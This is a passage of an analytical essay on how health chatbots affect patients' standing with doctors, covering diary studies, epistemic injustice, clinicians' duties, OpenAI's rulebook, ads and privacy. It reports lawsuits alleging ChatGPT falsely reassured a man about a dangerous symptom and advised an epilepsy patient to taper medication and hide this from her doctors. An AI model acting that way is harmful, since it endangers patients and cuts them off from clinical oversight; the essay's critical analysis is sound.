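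Much of what patients reported fits the advocates' argument. Eighteen of the 25 said that a chatbot had helped them describe their symptoms clearly. A dental patient went to an appointment with questions about what her crown would be made of, how she would chew afterwards and whether it would discolour. Another participant found that doctors sometimes avoided answering directly, and a chatbot suggested how to get a direct answer.

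Patients also checked chatbots' answers against clinicians' advice, and vice versa. They followed the doctor's advice with more confidence when the two matched, but when the two differed, they weighed the answers and sometimes challenged the doctor. One doctor recommended red-light and ozone therapy to a woman with vaginitis. According to a chatbot, the therapy was useful, but one seven-day round was enough and more could damage the tissue. She decided to stop after one round, and her doctor accepted this at the next visit. Some participants put the same question to several models because they doubted that any single one was professional enough.

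Comparing a chatbot's answers with a doctor's does not always weaken the doctor's authority. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients*, an interview study, found that patients trusted a chatbot more when it matched their physician's explanation and less when it did not. They used the doctor to judge the chatbot, the reverse of what the woman with vaginitis did.

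One of the diary patients, who had a disease of the uterus, was told by her doctor that she had to schedule surgery that day or there would be no bed. She wanted to think it over first and talk to the chatbot and her family, and she told the interviewers that "the initiative is in my own hands". She was under the same kind of pressure as the British women who signed consent forms for unwanted operations. The chatbot may have given her a reason to pause, though it could not guarantee her a bed if she waited.

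Cao and colleagues conclude that patients "reconfigured" the power dynamics with their doctors and gained "equal conversational status". They also warn of what they call fragile agency: patients feel able to act but often lack the expertise to notice when a chatbot is wrong, and they may trust a warm, well-organised answer more than they should.

The sample makes the conclusion about power hard to generalise. Participants were 25 years old on average, 21 of the 25 were women, and all but one had a university degree. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a chatbot study may already favour the technology. Of the 42 original participants, seven withdrew or lost contact, and the researchers excluded ten whose entries were too brief or had too little to do with their health. Some of those ten may have written little because the chatbots did not help them much. Participants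 also earned $1.50 for each entry that reported a consultation and nothing for days without one, which gave them a reason to keep using the chatbots. Three of the 25 did not see a clinician during the four weeks.

Even a perfect sample of diaries could not settle the question, because power is a relationship between people and the diaries record only the patient's side. A patient may feel like an equal without changing what the doctor does. The doctor who agreed to one round of light therapy might have agreed to it for anyone who asked. Without a comparison group, it's impossible to know whether the same patients would have done as well with a leaflet, a notebook or a well-informed friend. People who choose to consult a chatbot before an appointment may also be the ones who would have prepared and asked questions regardless. Assigning chatbots at random, as Chen and colleagues did in a Chinese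 hospital, avoids this last problem.

### Why information may not be enough

Even if the worker arrives with a clear account of the pain, three good questions and a correct understanding of the guidelines, the doctor may not listen. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term testimonial injustice for cases where a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of a prejudice about the kind of person the speaker is. If the doctor believes that warehouse workers exaggerate back pain to get sick notes, the worker's report of numbness will count for less than the same report from a dentist, however accurate it is.

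Kidd and Carel (2016) argue in *Epistemic Injustice and Illness* that chronically ill people are especially exposed to epistemic injustice. Clinicians may see them as too anxious or emotional to report their own condition reliably, or may stereotype them as "the moaner" or "the drama queen". Kidd and Carel also discuss participatory prejudice, the assumption that some people cannot tell which questions are relevant. Most patients have no medical training, so a clinician may dismiss their questions without considering them, including questions that a chatbot suggested.

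People who repeatedly go unheard may eventually stop speaking up. The setting can also silence them. Kidd and Carel quote a woman who learned that she needed an operation while sitting in a hospital gown that would not close. She said nothing, and later wrote, "It's very difficult to think without your pants on." Reading beforehand would not have helped her much at that moment.

This is a serious objection to the advocates' argument. It is consistent with Joseph-Williams and colleagues' conclusion that patients need power as well as knowledge, and it may explain why doctors discounted the knowledge of the diabetes patients in Greenhalgh and colleagues' study.

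But *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare* (Nielsen, Nordgaard and Henriksen, 2025) found no study that had measured how common testimonial injustice is in medicine. The literature relies on individual cases, and many of those allow another explanation. In one, a woman being stitched after childbirth says that it really hurts and asks about anaesthetic, and the doctor replies that there is no need because the stitching is nearly finished. Carel and Kidd treat this as a failure to take her testimony seriously. Nielsen and colleagues point out that if only one stitch remained, injecting an anaesthetic would have hurt more than leaving it out. In that case, the doctor should have explained this, but did not necessarily disbelieve her. They also stress that a doctor who passes over a remark because it is medically irrelevant does not commit testimonial injustice in Fricker's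 sense, which requires prejudice about the speaker.

But the objection doesn't depend entirely on prejudice. A doctor who believes the worker completely can still refuse the scan, and the patients in Adams and colleagues' survey kept quiet partly because they feared their care would suffer. Still, the Chinese antibiotics experiment showed that a single informed question can change what a doctor prescribes, even if the doctor becomes less friendly. Information sometimes gets results without any change in the patient's standing, so the objection cannot be right in every case.

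### Whether a chatbot can help patients to be heard

Defenders of chatbots can reply that chatbots give patients more than facts. The worker can rehearse saying "I would rather not have the injection" and ask the chatbot to answer as an impatient doctor would. A chatbot can also turn "my leg goes funny" into "numbness down the back of the left thigh since Monday". Carel and Kidd have argued that clinicians give less credit to patients who do not use medical language, though Nielsen and colleagues list this among the field's untested claims. If it is true, a chatbot could raise a patient's credibility without adding any new information.

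Chatbots can also give patients the confidence to seek care. One young woman in the diary study put off a gynaecological examination because she feared that doctors would think her reckless. She went after a conversation with the chatbot Doubao encouraged her. The conversation did not change any prejudice the doctors may have had, but her fear of it no longer kept her away.

Surveys suggest that doctors rarely dismiss patients outright for bringing up information from AI. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* asked 524 people who had discussed AI information about their symptoms with a doctor to choose the description that best fitted the doctor's reaction. About 58% chose a collaborative reaction, such as suggesting that they review the information together, while 8% described the doctor as dismissive or defensive. Another 24% reported a neutral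 reaction, such as saying "I see" and then giving their own assessment. That may be polite, but a doctor who had not really listened would look much the same to the patient. The survey result also leaves out patients who consulted a chatbot but did not dare to mention it.

Doctors' answers are more divided. Of the 393 physicians in *Navigating the artificial intelligence-informed patient*, 56% agreed that AI tools empower patients to make decisions about their health, but only about 41% thought the tools were good for the doctor-patient relationship, and 29% disagreed. Hospital physicians interviewed for *Barriers and Facilitators to Physician-Patient Communication in Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* were more comfortable with patients who used AI to understand their condition than with those who treated it as a substitute for clinical judgement, which suggests that they will listen to informed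 patients as long as the doctor still decides.

In *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care*, a Korean psychiatrist praised a "highly intelligent" patient who summarised conversations with a chatbot and asked for the doctor's opinion. Other patients compared their psychiatrists' advice with a chatbot's, and some psychiatrists felt that this undermined their authority or the treatment. The praise could support either side of the argument, because the psychiatrist may have listened because of the summaries or because the patient already seemed intelligent.

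The reply also has a drawback, even if it is correct. Kidd and Carel object that patients have to adopt professional language to be taken seriously. A chatbot helps its users do this but doesn't remove the requirement, and patients who still speak plainly may look worse by comparison. Also, if a chatbot turns the worker's feeling that something "is about to snap" into "mechanical low back pain" before the appointment, the doctor never hears the original words. Cao and colleagues warn that a chatbot could in this way lead a patient to stress irrelevant details and leave out important ones.

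An experiment could test how much wording matters. Actors could take the same symptoms to many clinicians, sometimes as a warehouse worker and sometimes as a dentist, and describe them either in plain words or in words a chatbot has polished. Suppose clinicians take the dentist more seriously when both speak plainly. If the polished version closes the gap, a chatbot can overcome at least some of the prejudice. If it helps both equally, chatbots help patients explain themselves but don't reduce the prejudice. If there is no gap when both speak plainly, testimonial injustice was not the obstacle, at least for this kind of patient. In some visits the actor could also mention having used a chatbot, to test whether that makes the patient less credible to clinicians.

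Rehearsal and confidence need to be tested in a trial with real patients, because actors playing patients do not fear the doctor. Researchers could randomly assign patients to a leaflet, a chatbot that only gives information, or a chatbot that also helps them practise, and then record the consultations. The main outcome should be whether the clinician responds to the patient's concern and either changes the plan or explains why not. If patients who practise do no better on that measure than those who only receive information, the reply is much weaker, however confident the patients feel. Nielsen and colleagues recommend studying the doctor's prejudices alongside the patient's experience, which would help to explain why doctors still don't listen to some well-rehearsed patients.

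## The case that clinicians' authority protects patients

Many medical ethicists think part of clinicians' authority is legitimate, although advocates of patient-facing chatbots tend to treat it as an obstacle. Illness makes people easy to exploit, and clinicians accept duties along with their power, so patients who stop relying on a clinician may lose some protection.

### What patients get in return for the doctor's power

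The warehouse worker with back pain sleeps badly, fears for the job and cannot check the doctor's advice. Reading about back pain would help the worker judge the advice, but would do little for the fear or the lack of sleep. Some people like this would rather leave the decision mostly to the doctor, as a minority of patients in Adams and colleagues' survey preferred to do. Handing over a decision is reasonable if the person who takes it on has to make it for the patient's good.

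Doctors' professional duties exist to ensure this. Doctors owe patients loyalty, which means putting patients' interests above their own. They must also keep what patients tell them confidential, a duty that goes back to Hippocrates, as Montanari Vergallo, Campanozzi and colleagues note in *How Could Artificial Intelligence Change the Doctor–Patient Relationship?* (2025). Licensing keeps untrained people from practising and lets a medical board remove doctors who behave badly, and patients can sue a doctor whose negligence harms them. Patients don't need to know any medicine to benefit from these rules. A doctor who orders scans dishonestly risks their career even if the worker cannot tell whether a scan was necessary.

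These duties create a bond that ethicists call the healing relationship. *Emergent challenges in the doctor-patient relationship*, part of a 2022 report by the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt for the Council of Europe, describes it as an ideal in which an expert doctor cares for a vulnerable patient. Mittelstadt admits that this ideal does not fit the "empowered" patient of recent decades. But he argues that people who use technology to look after themselves are still vulnerable, and that whoever supplies the expertise therefore takes on the doctor's obligations too. He wrote before ChatGPT's release and had telemedicine and medical websites in mind, but his reasoning applies at least as well to chatbots.

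A chatbot therefore leaves patients less protected if it weakens the clinician's authority without taking on the clinician's duties. Suppose a chatbot tells the worker that the numbness around the groin comes from a trapped nerve and will settle, and the worker cancels the appointment. A doctor who gave that advice would have to record it and could face a lawsuit or a medical board investigation. Nobody at the chatbot company has read the conversation, and it is unclear what duties the company has to the worker.

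Vulnerability alone cannot create such strong duties, though. A frightened patient may rely on a library book or a brother's opinion, but neither the author nor the brother owes that patient a doctor's loyalty. A better reason to hold chatbots to a higher standard is that they give personal advice. They respond to one person's symptoms and test results, ask follow-up questions and encourage the user to come back. A chatbot therefore resembles a doctor more than a book does, although it cannot examine anyone or write a prescription.

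### Four models of the relationship

How much a patient loses without a clinician depends on the clinician's role. *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (Emanuel and Emanuel, 1992) gives the best-known accounts of that role, describing four ideals and applying each to the same patient. She is 43, recently divorced and newly back at work, and surgeons have removed a breast tumour that had not spread to her lymph nodes. Evidence at the time suggested that removing only the lump and adding radiotherapy gave the same survival as removing the breast, but the benefit of chemotherapy for such patients was disputed.

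| Model | The patient's values | What the physician does | What the physician tells this patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | Objective, and shared with the physician | Decides what is best and selects information that will encourage her to agree | She should have radiotherapy and chemotherapy, and the radiotherapist is coming to see her |
| Informative | Fixed, and known to her | Gives her the facts and carries out her choice | The survival and recurrence figures for each option, and which trials she could join |
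| Interpretive | Unclear, or in conflict | Helps her work out what she wants | Radiotherapy without chemotherapy seems to suit her life at the moment, if the physician has understood her |
| Deliberative | Open to change through discussion | Argues for the health-related values most worth having, and leaves the decision to her | She should have radiotherapy and join a chemotherapy trial, partly for the sake of future patients |

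Advocates of chatbots mostly rely on the informative model, in which patients know what they want and lack only facts. If that is right, a chatbot can do much of the physician's job apart from the treatment itself. The other three models require an adviser who exercises judgement on the patient's behalf. Chatbots can imitate this by asking what matters to the user and recommending an option, but they are under no obligation to the user when they do so. In the deliberative example, the physician adds that she has no part in the trial she is recommending and that a different specialist would take over. A chatbot can make the same statement, but no medical board will discipline it for lying.

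Few ethicists now defend the paternalistic model. A Council of Europe committee, in its *Report on the Application of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2024), calls it outdated and prefers the deliberative model. The deliberative model is also contentious, because a doctor who argues for certain values seems to break guidance on the European convention on biomedicine. As Mittelstadt points out in *Theoretical framework of the doctor-patient relationship*, part of his report, that guidance requires consent to rest on objective information, without "any pressure from anyone". The defensible version of the protective view therefore gives clinicians authority to advise, and sometimes to refuse a treatment, but not to decide for a competent patient.

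Emanuel and Emanuel also mention a fifth, "instrumental" model, in which the physician pursues some goal other than the patient's good. They reject it as an aberration, as in the Tuskegee study, where researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated to observe the disease. Mittelstadt takes this as a warning about health systems that adopt AI to save money. It's also a warning about doctors, because the Tuskegee researchers had medical authority and used it against their patients.

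### Whether the protection comes from the authority

A doctor's duties can protect patients who don't defer to the doctor, although the protective view combines duty and deference. Those duties do not lapse because the patient has read the guidelines. When Liz Salmi sent her doctor evidence against a drug she was taking, the doctor still had to check it and supervise the taper. Salmi deferred less than most patients and lost no protection. Less deference is dangerous mainly when patients stop seeing the clinician, reject good advice or hide what they are doing.

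Sometimes, however, clinicians' authority itself protects people. If a doctor tells the worker to go to hospital tonight and a chatbot calls the numbness harmless, the worker's safety depends on believing the doctor. The Council of Europe committee worries that patients who use AI alone may rely less on professional advice. It also says that AI systems "do not ask questions", but current chatbots often do, and one that asks good questions is a more serious rival to the doctor than the committee assumed.

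Many Americans share the worry. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, 47% expected AI to make the relationship between patients and doctors worse and 10% expected it to improve, Pasquini reports in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026). These figures measure expectations, not AI's actual effect on the relationship. The question was also about AI in general, so some respondents may have been thinking of software that doctors use. Still, 78% were open to AI translating information for patients, according to Tanatarova's *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (2026), a Newsweek guide.

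### Two lawsuits against OpenAI

Two cases filed in California in 2026 may help settle whether a chatbot's developer owes its users anything like a clinician's duty. Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in July. His allegations appear in the *Winters Complaint* (2026), published by Tech Justice Law, the group representing him.

Winters began using ChatGPT in June 2024, when it ran on the GPT-4o model. That October he asked about numbness in his thigh, and ChatGPT told him when to seek medical attention and to consult a healthcare provider. He alleges that such reminders had become rarer by early 2025. When he asked about a prostate test, the chatbot asked whether the results were his own and offered to help with a treatment plan. It later diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood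 pressure, and encouraged him to rest in a recliner and move little. In July 2025 he asked about tenderness in his groin and whether he should go to hospital. The chatbot allegedly told him it was "not something dangerous" and appealed to his faith in God. Hours later, blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him, and he says his doctors thought his immobility was the likely cause.

The second case concerns Bowen Wan, an Amazon software engineer in Seattle who had epilepsy and died in February 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October, alleging that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence by designing a schedule for tapering her anti-seizure medication (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). The complaint describes a reduction in her daily dose of lamotrigine from 400 milligrams to zero. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped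 Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested the claim that this contributed to her death.

Her parents also allege that the chatbot advised her to hide the changes from her doctors, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*. If true, this is the clearest example of what people who hold the protective view fear. A chatbot's bad advice does less damage when a doctor hears about it in time, and a patient who keeps it secret loses that safeguard.

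The legal claims are narrower than the ethical question. Winters argues that ChatGPT was a defective product with inadequate warnings, and that OpenAI should have taken reasonable care in designing it. Any manufacturer owes its customers roughly these duties, which fall well short of the loyalty a doctor owes a patient. His claim of unlicensed practice comes closer to that standard. California forbids practising medicine without a physician's certificate, and Winters argues that breaking this rule creates a presumption of negligence. He also relies on a newer law against AI systems that imply they are licensed professionals, but it took effect about six months after his embolism.

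Winters wants the court to make ChatGPT refuse questions about diagnosis and treatment, and to halt OpenAI's consumer health products until independent auditors find them safe. Even if the court granted all of this, ChatGPT's users would not gain a doctor's protection, because the order would stop the chatbot from acting as a doctor without holding it to a doctor's standards. It would also take away answers that other patients find useful.

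OpenAI responded that ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. If a chatbot is not doing a doctor's job, it is harder to argue that its developer has a doctor's duties. Mittelstadt would presumably answer that the duties follow from the patient's need, not from how the supplier describes the product. A court is more likely to ask how the product behaved and whether people could be expected to rely on it.

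Neither case had produced a reported ruling by 1 December, when Tanatarova described both only as filed. In *AI in Health Care*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff advises businesses to prepare before claims like these become settled law. Another family had already sued OpenAI in May over a student's fatal overdose, although press coverage called the Winters case the first of its kind. That family alleged that the student followed ChatGPT's advice on mixing drugs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). A few lawsuits cannot show how often chatbots cause harm, because people whom a chatbot sends to hospital in time have no reason to sue. Winters's evidence also concerns a model from 2024.

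### When the duties fail or no clinician is available

Critics of the protective view reply that it compares chatbots with medicine as it ought to be. Winters's own story supports them. He alleges that doctors largely dismissed his symptoms at one appointment after another from 2022 until he received a diagnosis in 2024. Khaleej Times' *Frustrated by the medical system, patients turn to AI* (2026) describes Wendy Goldberg, a 79-year-old retired lawyer in Los Angeles who asked her doctor how much protein she should eat to strengthen her bones. The doctor advised her to stop smoking and avoid alcohol, though she neither smokes nor drinks. Her doctor had every duty that the protective view relies on, but she still felt that nobody had read her question.

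In "Why Patients Ask the Chatbot First", a July 2026 commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Robert Shpiner, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, accepts that chatbots are often inaccurate but argues that warnings about this ignore why people use them. "The attraction is not that the tool is wise but that it is available," he writes, in a passage quoted in Patient Care Online's *Rethinking the Physician Response to Patient AI Use, With Robert Shpiner, MD* (2026). He thinks trust depends on practical matters such as how soon patients can get an appointment and how quickly someone answers their messages.

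The share of US adults with a lot of trust in physicians and hospitals dropped from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024, according to Patient Care Online's *Patient AI Use and the Decline of Physician Trust*. Trust may have been unusually high at the start of that period, the first spring of the pandemic. Chatbots can't explain much of the decline, because only a small minority of adults were regularly using them for health by January 2024.

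The argument about access is hard to rebut when someone has no doctor. Clinicians generally owe their duties to people they have accepted as patients, so someone who cannot get an appointment does not give up a doctor's loyalty by using a chatbot. Laura Adams, a senior adviser to the National Academy of Medicine, told Scientific American that the fair comparison for a chatbot is often no care at all, and that it is "better than nothing". That is true only if the advice leads to a better decision than the person would have made without it. A chatbot can leave someone worse off if it wrongly reassures them about a dangerous symptom.

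The argument also applies to fewer people than it may seem to. In KFF's March poll, far more users turned to AI because they wanted a quick answer than because of cost or because they had no provider or couldn't get an appointment. Many of those who wanted a quick answer presumably have a doctor they can't reach late at night, and a chatbot could damage that protective relationship. Wan's parents allege that she had doctors and hid the changes from them, and Winters was asking whether to go to a hospital he could reach, so both had access to some care without a chatbot.

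Shpiner suggests that medical practices should run their own chatbot for patients and have staff review the conversations within a day or so, much as emergency nurses check the previous day's discharges. A patient who described a badly swollen leg overnight could then get a call from someone with a duty to act. This would make clinicians responsible for the chatbot, as the protective view requires. But reviewing the conversations would take staff time, and Shpiner himself complains that doctors have only 15 minutes for each patient.

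## The case that chatbots shift authority to their makers and operators

A patient who stops deferring to a doctor may start deferring to a chatbot. Suppose the warehouse worker with back pain turns down an injection on a chatbot's advice without asking why. The worker is no more independent than before. Chen and colleagues cite research in which a large majority of users followed a chatbot's personal advice, even when the stakes were high. Some of those users may have weighed the reasons first, so the finding doesn't prove deference, but it suggests how much influence a chatbot's developer could have.

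The developer's aims are also harder to see than the doctor's. The worker can ask the doctor whether the clinic earns money from injections. The worker would have to read a long rulebook, an advertising policy and a privacy notice to learn what the developer wants from its chatbot, which few patients will do.

### Rules that protect the developer

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), the company's public rulebook for its models, gives three goals: to make useful models, to prevent serious harm, and to keep the company's "license to operate" by "protecting it from legal and reputational harm". On medical questions, the model should "equip the user with information without providing definitive advice" and briefly point to a professional when appropriate.

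In one of the rulebook's examples, a user gets dizzy on standing up and asks what is wrong. A good answer explains that a sudden drop in blood pressure is the typical cause, suggests standing up slowly and describes when to see a doctor. The answer "You have orthostatic hypotension" breaks the rule, although it names the same condition. On mental health, the model should also avoid recommending specific treatments or drugs. OpenAI revised the rulebook in August 2026, but the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* do not concern medical advice. Anthropic has described similar caution in its chatbot Claude, according to Chen and colleagues.

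This kind of caution can bias advice. If a chatbot recommends a painkiller and the worker reacts badly to it, they may sue the developer. If it recommends a pointless scan, the worker, an insurer or the health system pays for it, and nobody is likely to sue. Chen and colleagues argue that developers therefore have a reason to restrain their models on drugs but not on tests. The result is directional advice, which systematically favours some choices because of how the adviser was designed. The researchers found this bias in the chatbot they tested. Such advice can leave the worker thinking that a scan is the safe choice even when every sentence in it is true.

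The motive is an inference, though. OpenAI has published its goal of limiting legal exposure and its rule on medical advice, but nothing that shows the goal produced the rule. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company's goals are not direct instructions to the model, although they should help to settle ambiguous cases. Concern for patients would also justify much of this caution, since a chatbot can't examine the worker or watch for side effects. Chen and colleagues accept that guardrails serve both purposes. They also cite audits in which chatbots gave more disclaimers and referrals for more urgent problems, as a rule written for patients' benefit would require.

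Models differ widely in how cautious they are about drugs, which is the better evidence that developers' choices matter. Chen and colleagues think this variation would be strange if the models' answers all simply reflected the medical evidence.

Developers also have reasons to be less cautious. People would probably stop using a chatbot that referred every question to a professional, and OpenAI treats a bare refusal as a fault. In the rulebook's example about buying shares, a reply that only says the chatbot is not a licensed adviser counts as a violation. Scott Winters, the former pastor who is suing OpenAI, alleges that ChatGPT reminded him to see a doctor less often as he continued using it. Whether a chatbot is too cautious or not cautious enough, a company has decided how much caution the patient gets.

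### Advertising in consumer chatbots

In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called combining advertising with AI "uniquely unsettling" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *OpenAI's New Business Model*, 2026). OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. They appear below the answers on the free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. Free users can remove the ads by accepting fewer messages and features. People who ask a chatbot because they can't afford a doctor are probably more likely than others to be on these plans.

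OpenAI's rules on ads and health have changed quickly. When it launched ads in ChatGPT, OpenAI said they would not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health". In April it stopped blocking them by default near medical advice, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. Under OpenAI's *Ad policies*, as updated on 20 November, ads still may not appear in a conversation about a sensitive health condition of the user, a relative or a close friend. But OpenAI may now approve American advertisers that sell health insurance, hospital care, dietary supplements or medical tests.

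It is hard to tell when a conversation is personal enough to be free of ads. Someone who writes "My back has hurt for six weeks and my leg is numb" presumably won't see ads, but the same person might if they open a new chat a minute later and ask "What does an MRI scan show?" OpenAI considers whether the subject is central to the conversation, and a passing reference to it does not necessarily keep ads out.

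SE Ranking, a company that sells ad-tracking software, analysed about 50,000 commercial ChatGPT prompts in July and found ads on 28.7% of those about healthcare, slightly more than the 25.9% for all subjects. Search Engine Journal rightly warns that this does not show OpenAI breaking its own rule, because these were commercial queries, not personal conversations about health. It does show that healthcare is now an ordinary market for ChatGPT ads.

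None of this shows that an advertiser has changed a medical answer. OpenAI says that ads run on separate systems from the chat model. It also says that advertisers cannot alter answers or read conversations, and receive only totals such as views and clicks. The company has publicly committed to training its models to answer for the user's benefit, not for revenue.

Ads could still affect patients without changing the chatbot's answers. If a chatbot already tends to favor tests, an ad for a testing company below its answer adds to that influence. Insurance may create another conflict of interest. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), the January announcement of its first dedicated health product, suggested using the chatbot to understand the tradeoffs between insurance options, and OpenAI can now take money from health insurers for ads. The announcement also listed apps that users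 could connect, including Weight Watchers and the lab-testing service Function, and said that ChatGPT might suggest an app when helpful. It mentioned no payment for these suggestions, but patients would find it hard to notice if OpenAI began accepting it.

A health conversation might also influence the ads that a user sees elsewhere. If personalisation is on, OpenAI may use past chats and memories to choose ads, and its FAQ lists no exception for chats about health. OpenAI has promised not to target ads using connected medical records, but that promise doesn't cover symptoms that a worker types into a chat.

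### When a hospital or insurer runs the chatbot

Chatbots run by insurers or care providers create a more direct conflict of interest, because the organisation that explains the options may also pay for them or profit from them. An insurer saves money if a patient chooses exercises over surgery, while a hospital that charges for each procedure earns more from the surgery. The organisation can also approve or refuse the treatment being discussed.

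OpenAI's October 2025 rulebook gives operators, the businesses that build chatbots on its models, a lot of freedom. Their instructions take priority over the user's. They can override the model's default of giving a balanced view, and they can keep their instructions private. Normally the model should not quietly follow an instruction in a way that misleads the user, but OpenAI makes an exception for instructions the business has marked as confidential. In one example, a company tells its customer service chatbot to use empathetic language when refusing a refund and not to reveal this instruction. An insurer could give its chatbot a very similar instruction for refusing requests for surgery.

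Businesses cannot override OpenAI's fixed rules, such as those against direct physical harm, and its usage policies forbid some forms of intentional deception. But not all of OpenAI's promises about openness in ChatGPT extend to the products these businesses build. OpenAI encourages businesses to follow the same principles but does not require them to.

OpenAI defends this latitude by arguing that businesses that restrict their users too much will be less competitive in an open market. This argument is reasonable for online shops but weak for health insurance, because a worker may have whichever insurer their employer chose. Medical advice is also a credence good, so a patient may never find out that the chatbot left out a better option, and won't switch providers over an omission they don't know about.

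All of this describes what one developer permits, and it is not evidence that any hospital or insurer has used a chatbot to steer patients. A hospital that did so would also take a legal risk, since it could presumably face the same kind of claim as if one of its doctors had hidden the option. The danger seems greater with an insurer, which has more to gain and is not the patient's clinician.

### Who can keep and use the conversation

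The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), applies based on who holds the information, not how sensitive it is. Andrew Crawford, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, explains in Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) that HIPAA covers holders such as healthcare providers and insurers. The country has no general privacy law that covers other holders, so each company largely sets its own rules. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) notes that consumer health apps fall outside HIPAA and that OpenAI does not describe its product as HIPAA-compliant.

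HIPAA therefore protects the worker's scan report at the clinic, but not the copy the worker uploads to ChatGPT. Some state laws partly fill the gap. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice*, updated on 19 November 2026, acknowledges that some of what users provide may count as consumer health data under laws in Washington and Nevada. HIPAA would normally cover a chatbot run by a hospital or insurer, but a worker who uses the insurer's chatbot is confiding in the organisation that decides which treatments to pay for.

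Companies can change the rules they set, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. In January, its health product was a separate space within ChatGPT. OpenAI said that information from that space would never flow into other chats, and that it did not train its foundation models on conversations there. By July, it had found that over 70% of health conversations among people with access took place outside the space, so it let ChatGPT use connected records in any chat, with the user's permission. It still promised not to train on conversations that used those records, "regardless of the model-training setting" the user had chosen.

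That promise lasted less than four months. Under the November notice, OpenAI still does not train its foundation models on the connected records, but it may use conversations that refer to them to improve its models unless the user opts out. This is a substantial change, because a conversation about a scan report can contain most of the report. Someone who connected their records in July because of the earlier promise would have to notice the change before they could opt out.

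Under the notice, OpenAI may also share the data with companies that provide services such as hosting and customer support. It may disclose the data in a business transaction, to comply with the law or to protect itself against legal liability. OpenAI says it does not sell users' personal data. If the worker disconnects a clinic's records, OpenAI deletes its synced copy within 30 days, but anything ChatGPT has repeated in a conversation stays until the worker also deletes that conversation.

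Some users overestimate how much the law protects them. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 Americans who used general chatbots for mental health support. Participants wrongly believed that HIPAA protected these conversations as it would a session with a licensed therapist. They also took the chatbot's apparent empathy as a sign that someone was accountable for what happened to their words. The interviews date from 2024 and cannot establish how common the mistake is, because the sample was small and probably more comfortable with technology than most patients. People who know less about technology may well be more confused.

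OpenAI's notices state what the company may do with health conversations. They do not show that this has harmed anyone, for instance because an employer or a court obtained a conversation about an illness. But the company already has its own information advantage over users. It can study what hundreds of millions of people worry about, including things they have never told a doctor, while those people know little about how it uses what it learns.

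### Whether clinicians are any more neutral

Defenders of chatbots reply that clinicians have interests too. The Chinese hospital in Chen and colleagues' experiment earns more when it provides more services. But its doctors' pay does not depend on drug sales, and the hospital is not allowed to mark up medicines, so profit does not easily explain why some of its doctors prescribe so much. Chen and colleagues also cite research on doctors who order tests to protect themselves from lawsuits and disputes, the same motive they attribute to chatbot developers.

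This reply refutes the idea that patients are leaving neutral advisers for biased ones. A patient may even do better with two biased advisers than with one, if their biases differ. For example, a doctor who prescribes too readily and a chatbot that is cautious about recommending drugs can offset each other's biases.

When a doctor and a chatbot are biased in the same direction, consulting both makes matters worse. A hospital may earn money from a scan, the doctor may avoid blame by ordering it, and the chatbot's developer risks almost nothing by recommending it. The patient then hears the same advice from both and mistakes the agreement for independent confirmation. Scale matters too, because a doctor's bad habits affect that doctor's patients, whereas a change to ChatGPT's rules could affect everyone who asks it about health. The doctor, unlike the developer, also has a professional duty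 to put the patient's interests first.

### What comparisons and audits can catch

Patients can also compare several chatbots, as some diary-keepers in Cao and colleagues' study did. This should work well against a bias specific to one company. If an insurer's chatbot never mentions surgery and two consumer chatbots do, the worker has good reason to ask about surgery at the next appointment.

Consulting several chatbots does little to correct a bias that the whole industry shares. When Chen and colleagues gave their patients' opening messages to six widely used models from five developers, all six leaned towards tests and away from drugs, though to very different degrees. A worker who consulted all of them would probably feel surer that the scan was needed, without having any better reason to. Each extra chatbot also gives another company the worker's health information.

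A stronger reply is that outsiders can inspect a developer's rules and test its model far more easily than they can study a clinician's habits. No one publishes the rules a particular doctor follows for back pain. To test doctors, Currie and colleagues had to train actors and send them to clinics, but a researcher can ask a chatbot a thousand questions in an afternoon, then change one detail and ask them again. Chen and colleagues' comparison of models shows that such an audit can reveal a bias that no patient would notice alone.

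OpenAI has made such audits easier by publishing its rulebook and, since March 2026, a set of tests of how well its models follow it. OpenAI reports that the later GPT-5 models had compliance rates in the mid-to-high 80 per cent range. The company admits in its account of the rulebook that its models do not yet fully follow the rules and that the rulebook leaves out some internal policies. The tests cover only text and include few examples for each rule.

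A compliance score also can't show whether the rule is good for patients. A model that always gave information without definitive advice could score 100% and still send too many people for scans. To find that out, someone would have to compare the answers with medical guidelines or follow what happens to patients afterwards. Audits are least useful where the conflict of interest is greatest, because an insurer can keep its chatbot's instructions private and may let only its own members use it.

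## Whether chatbot use changes the consultation

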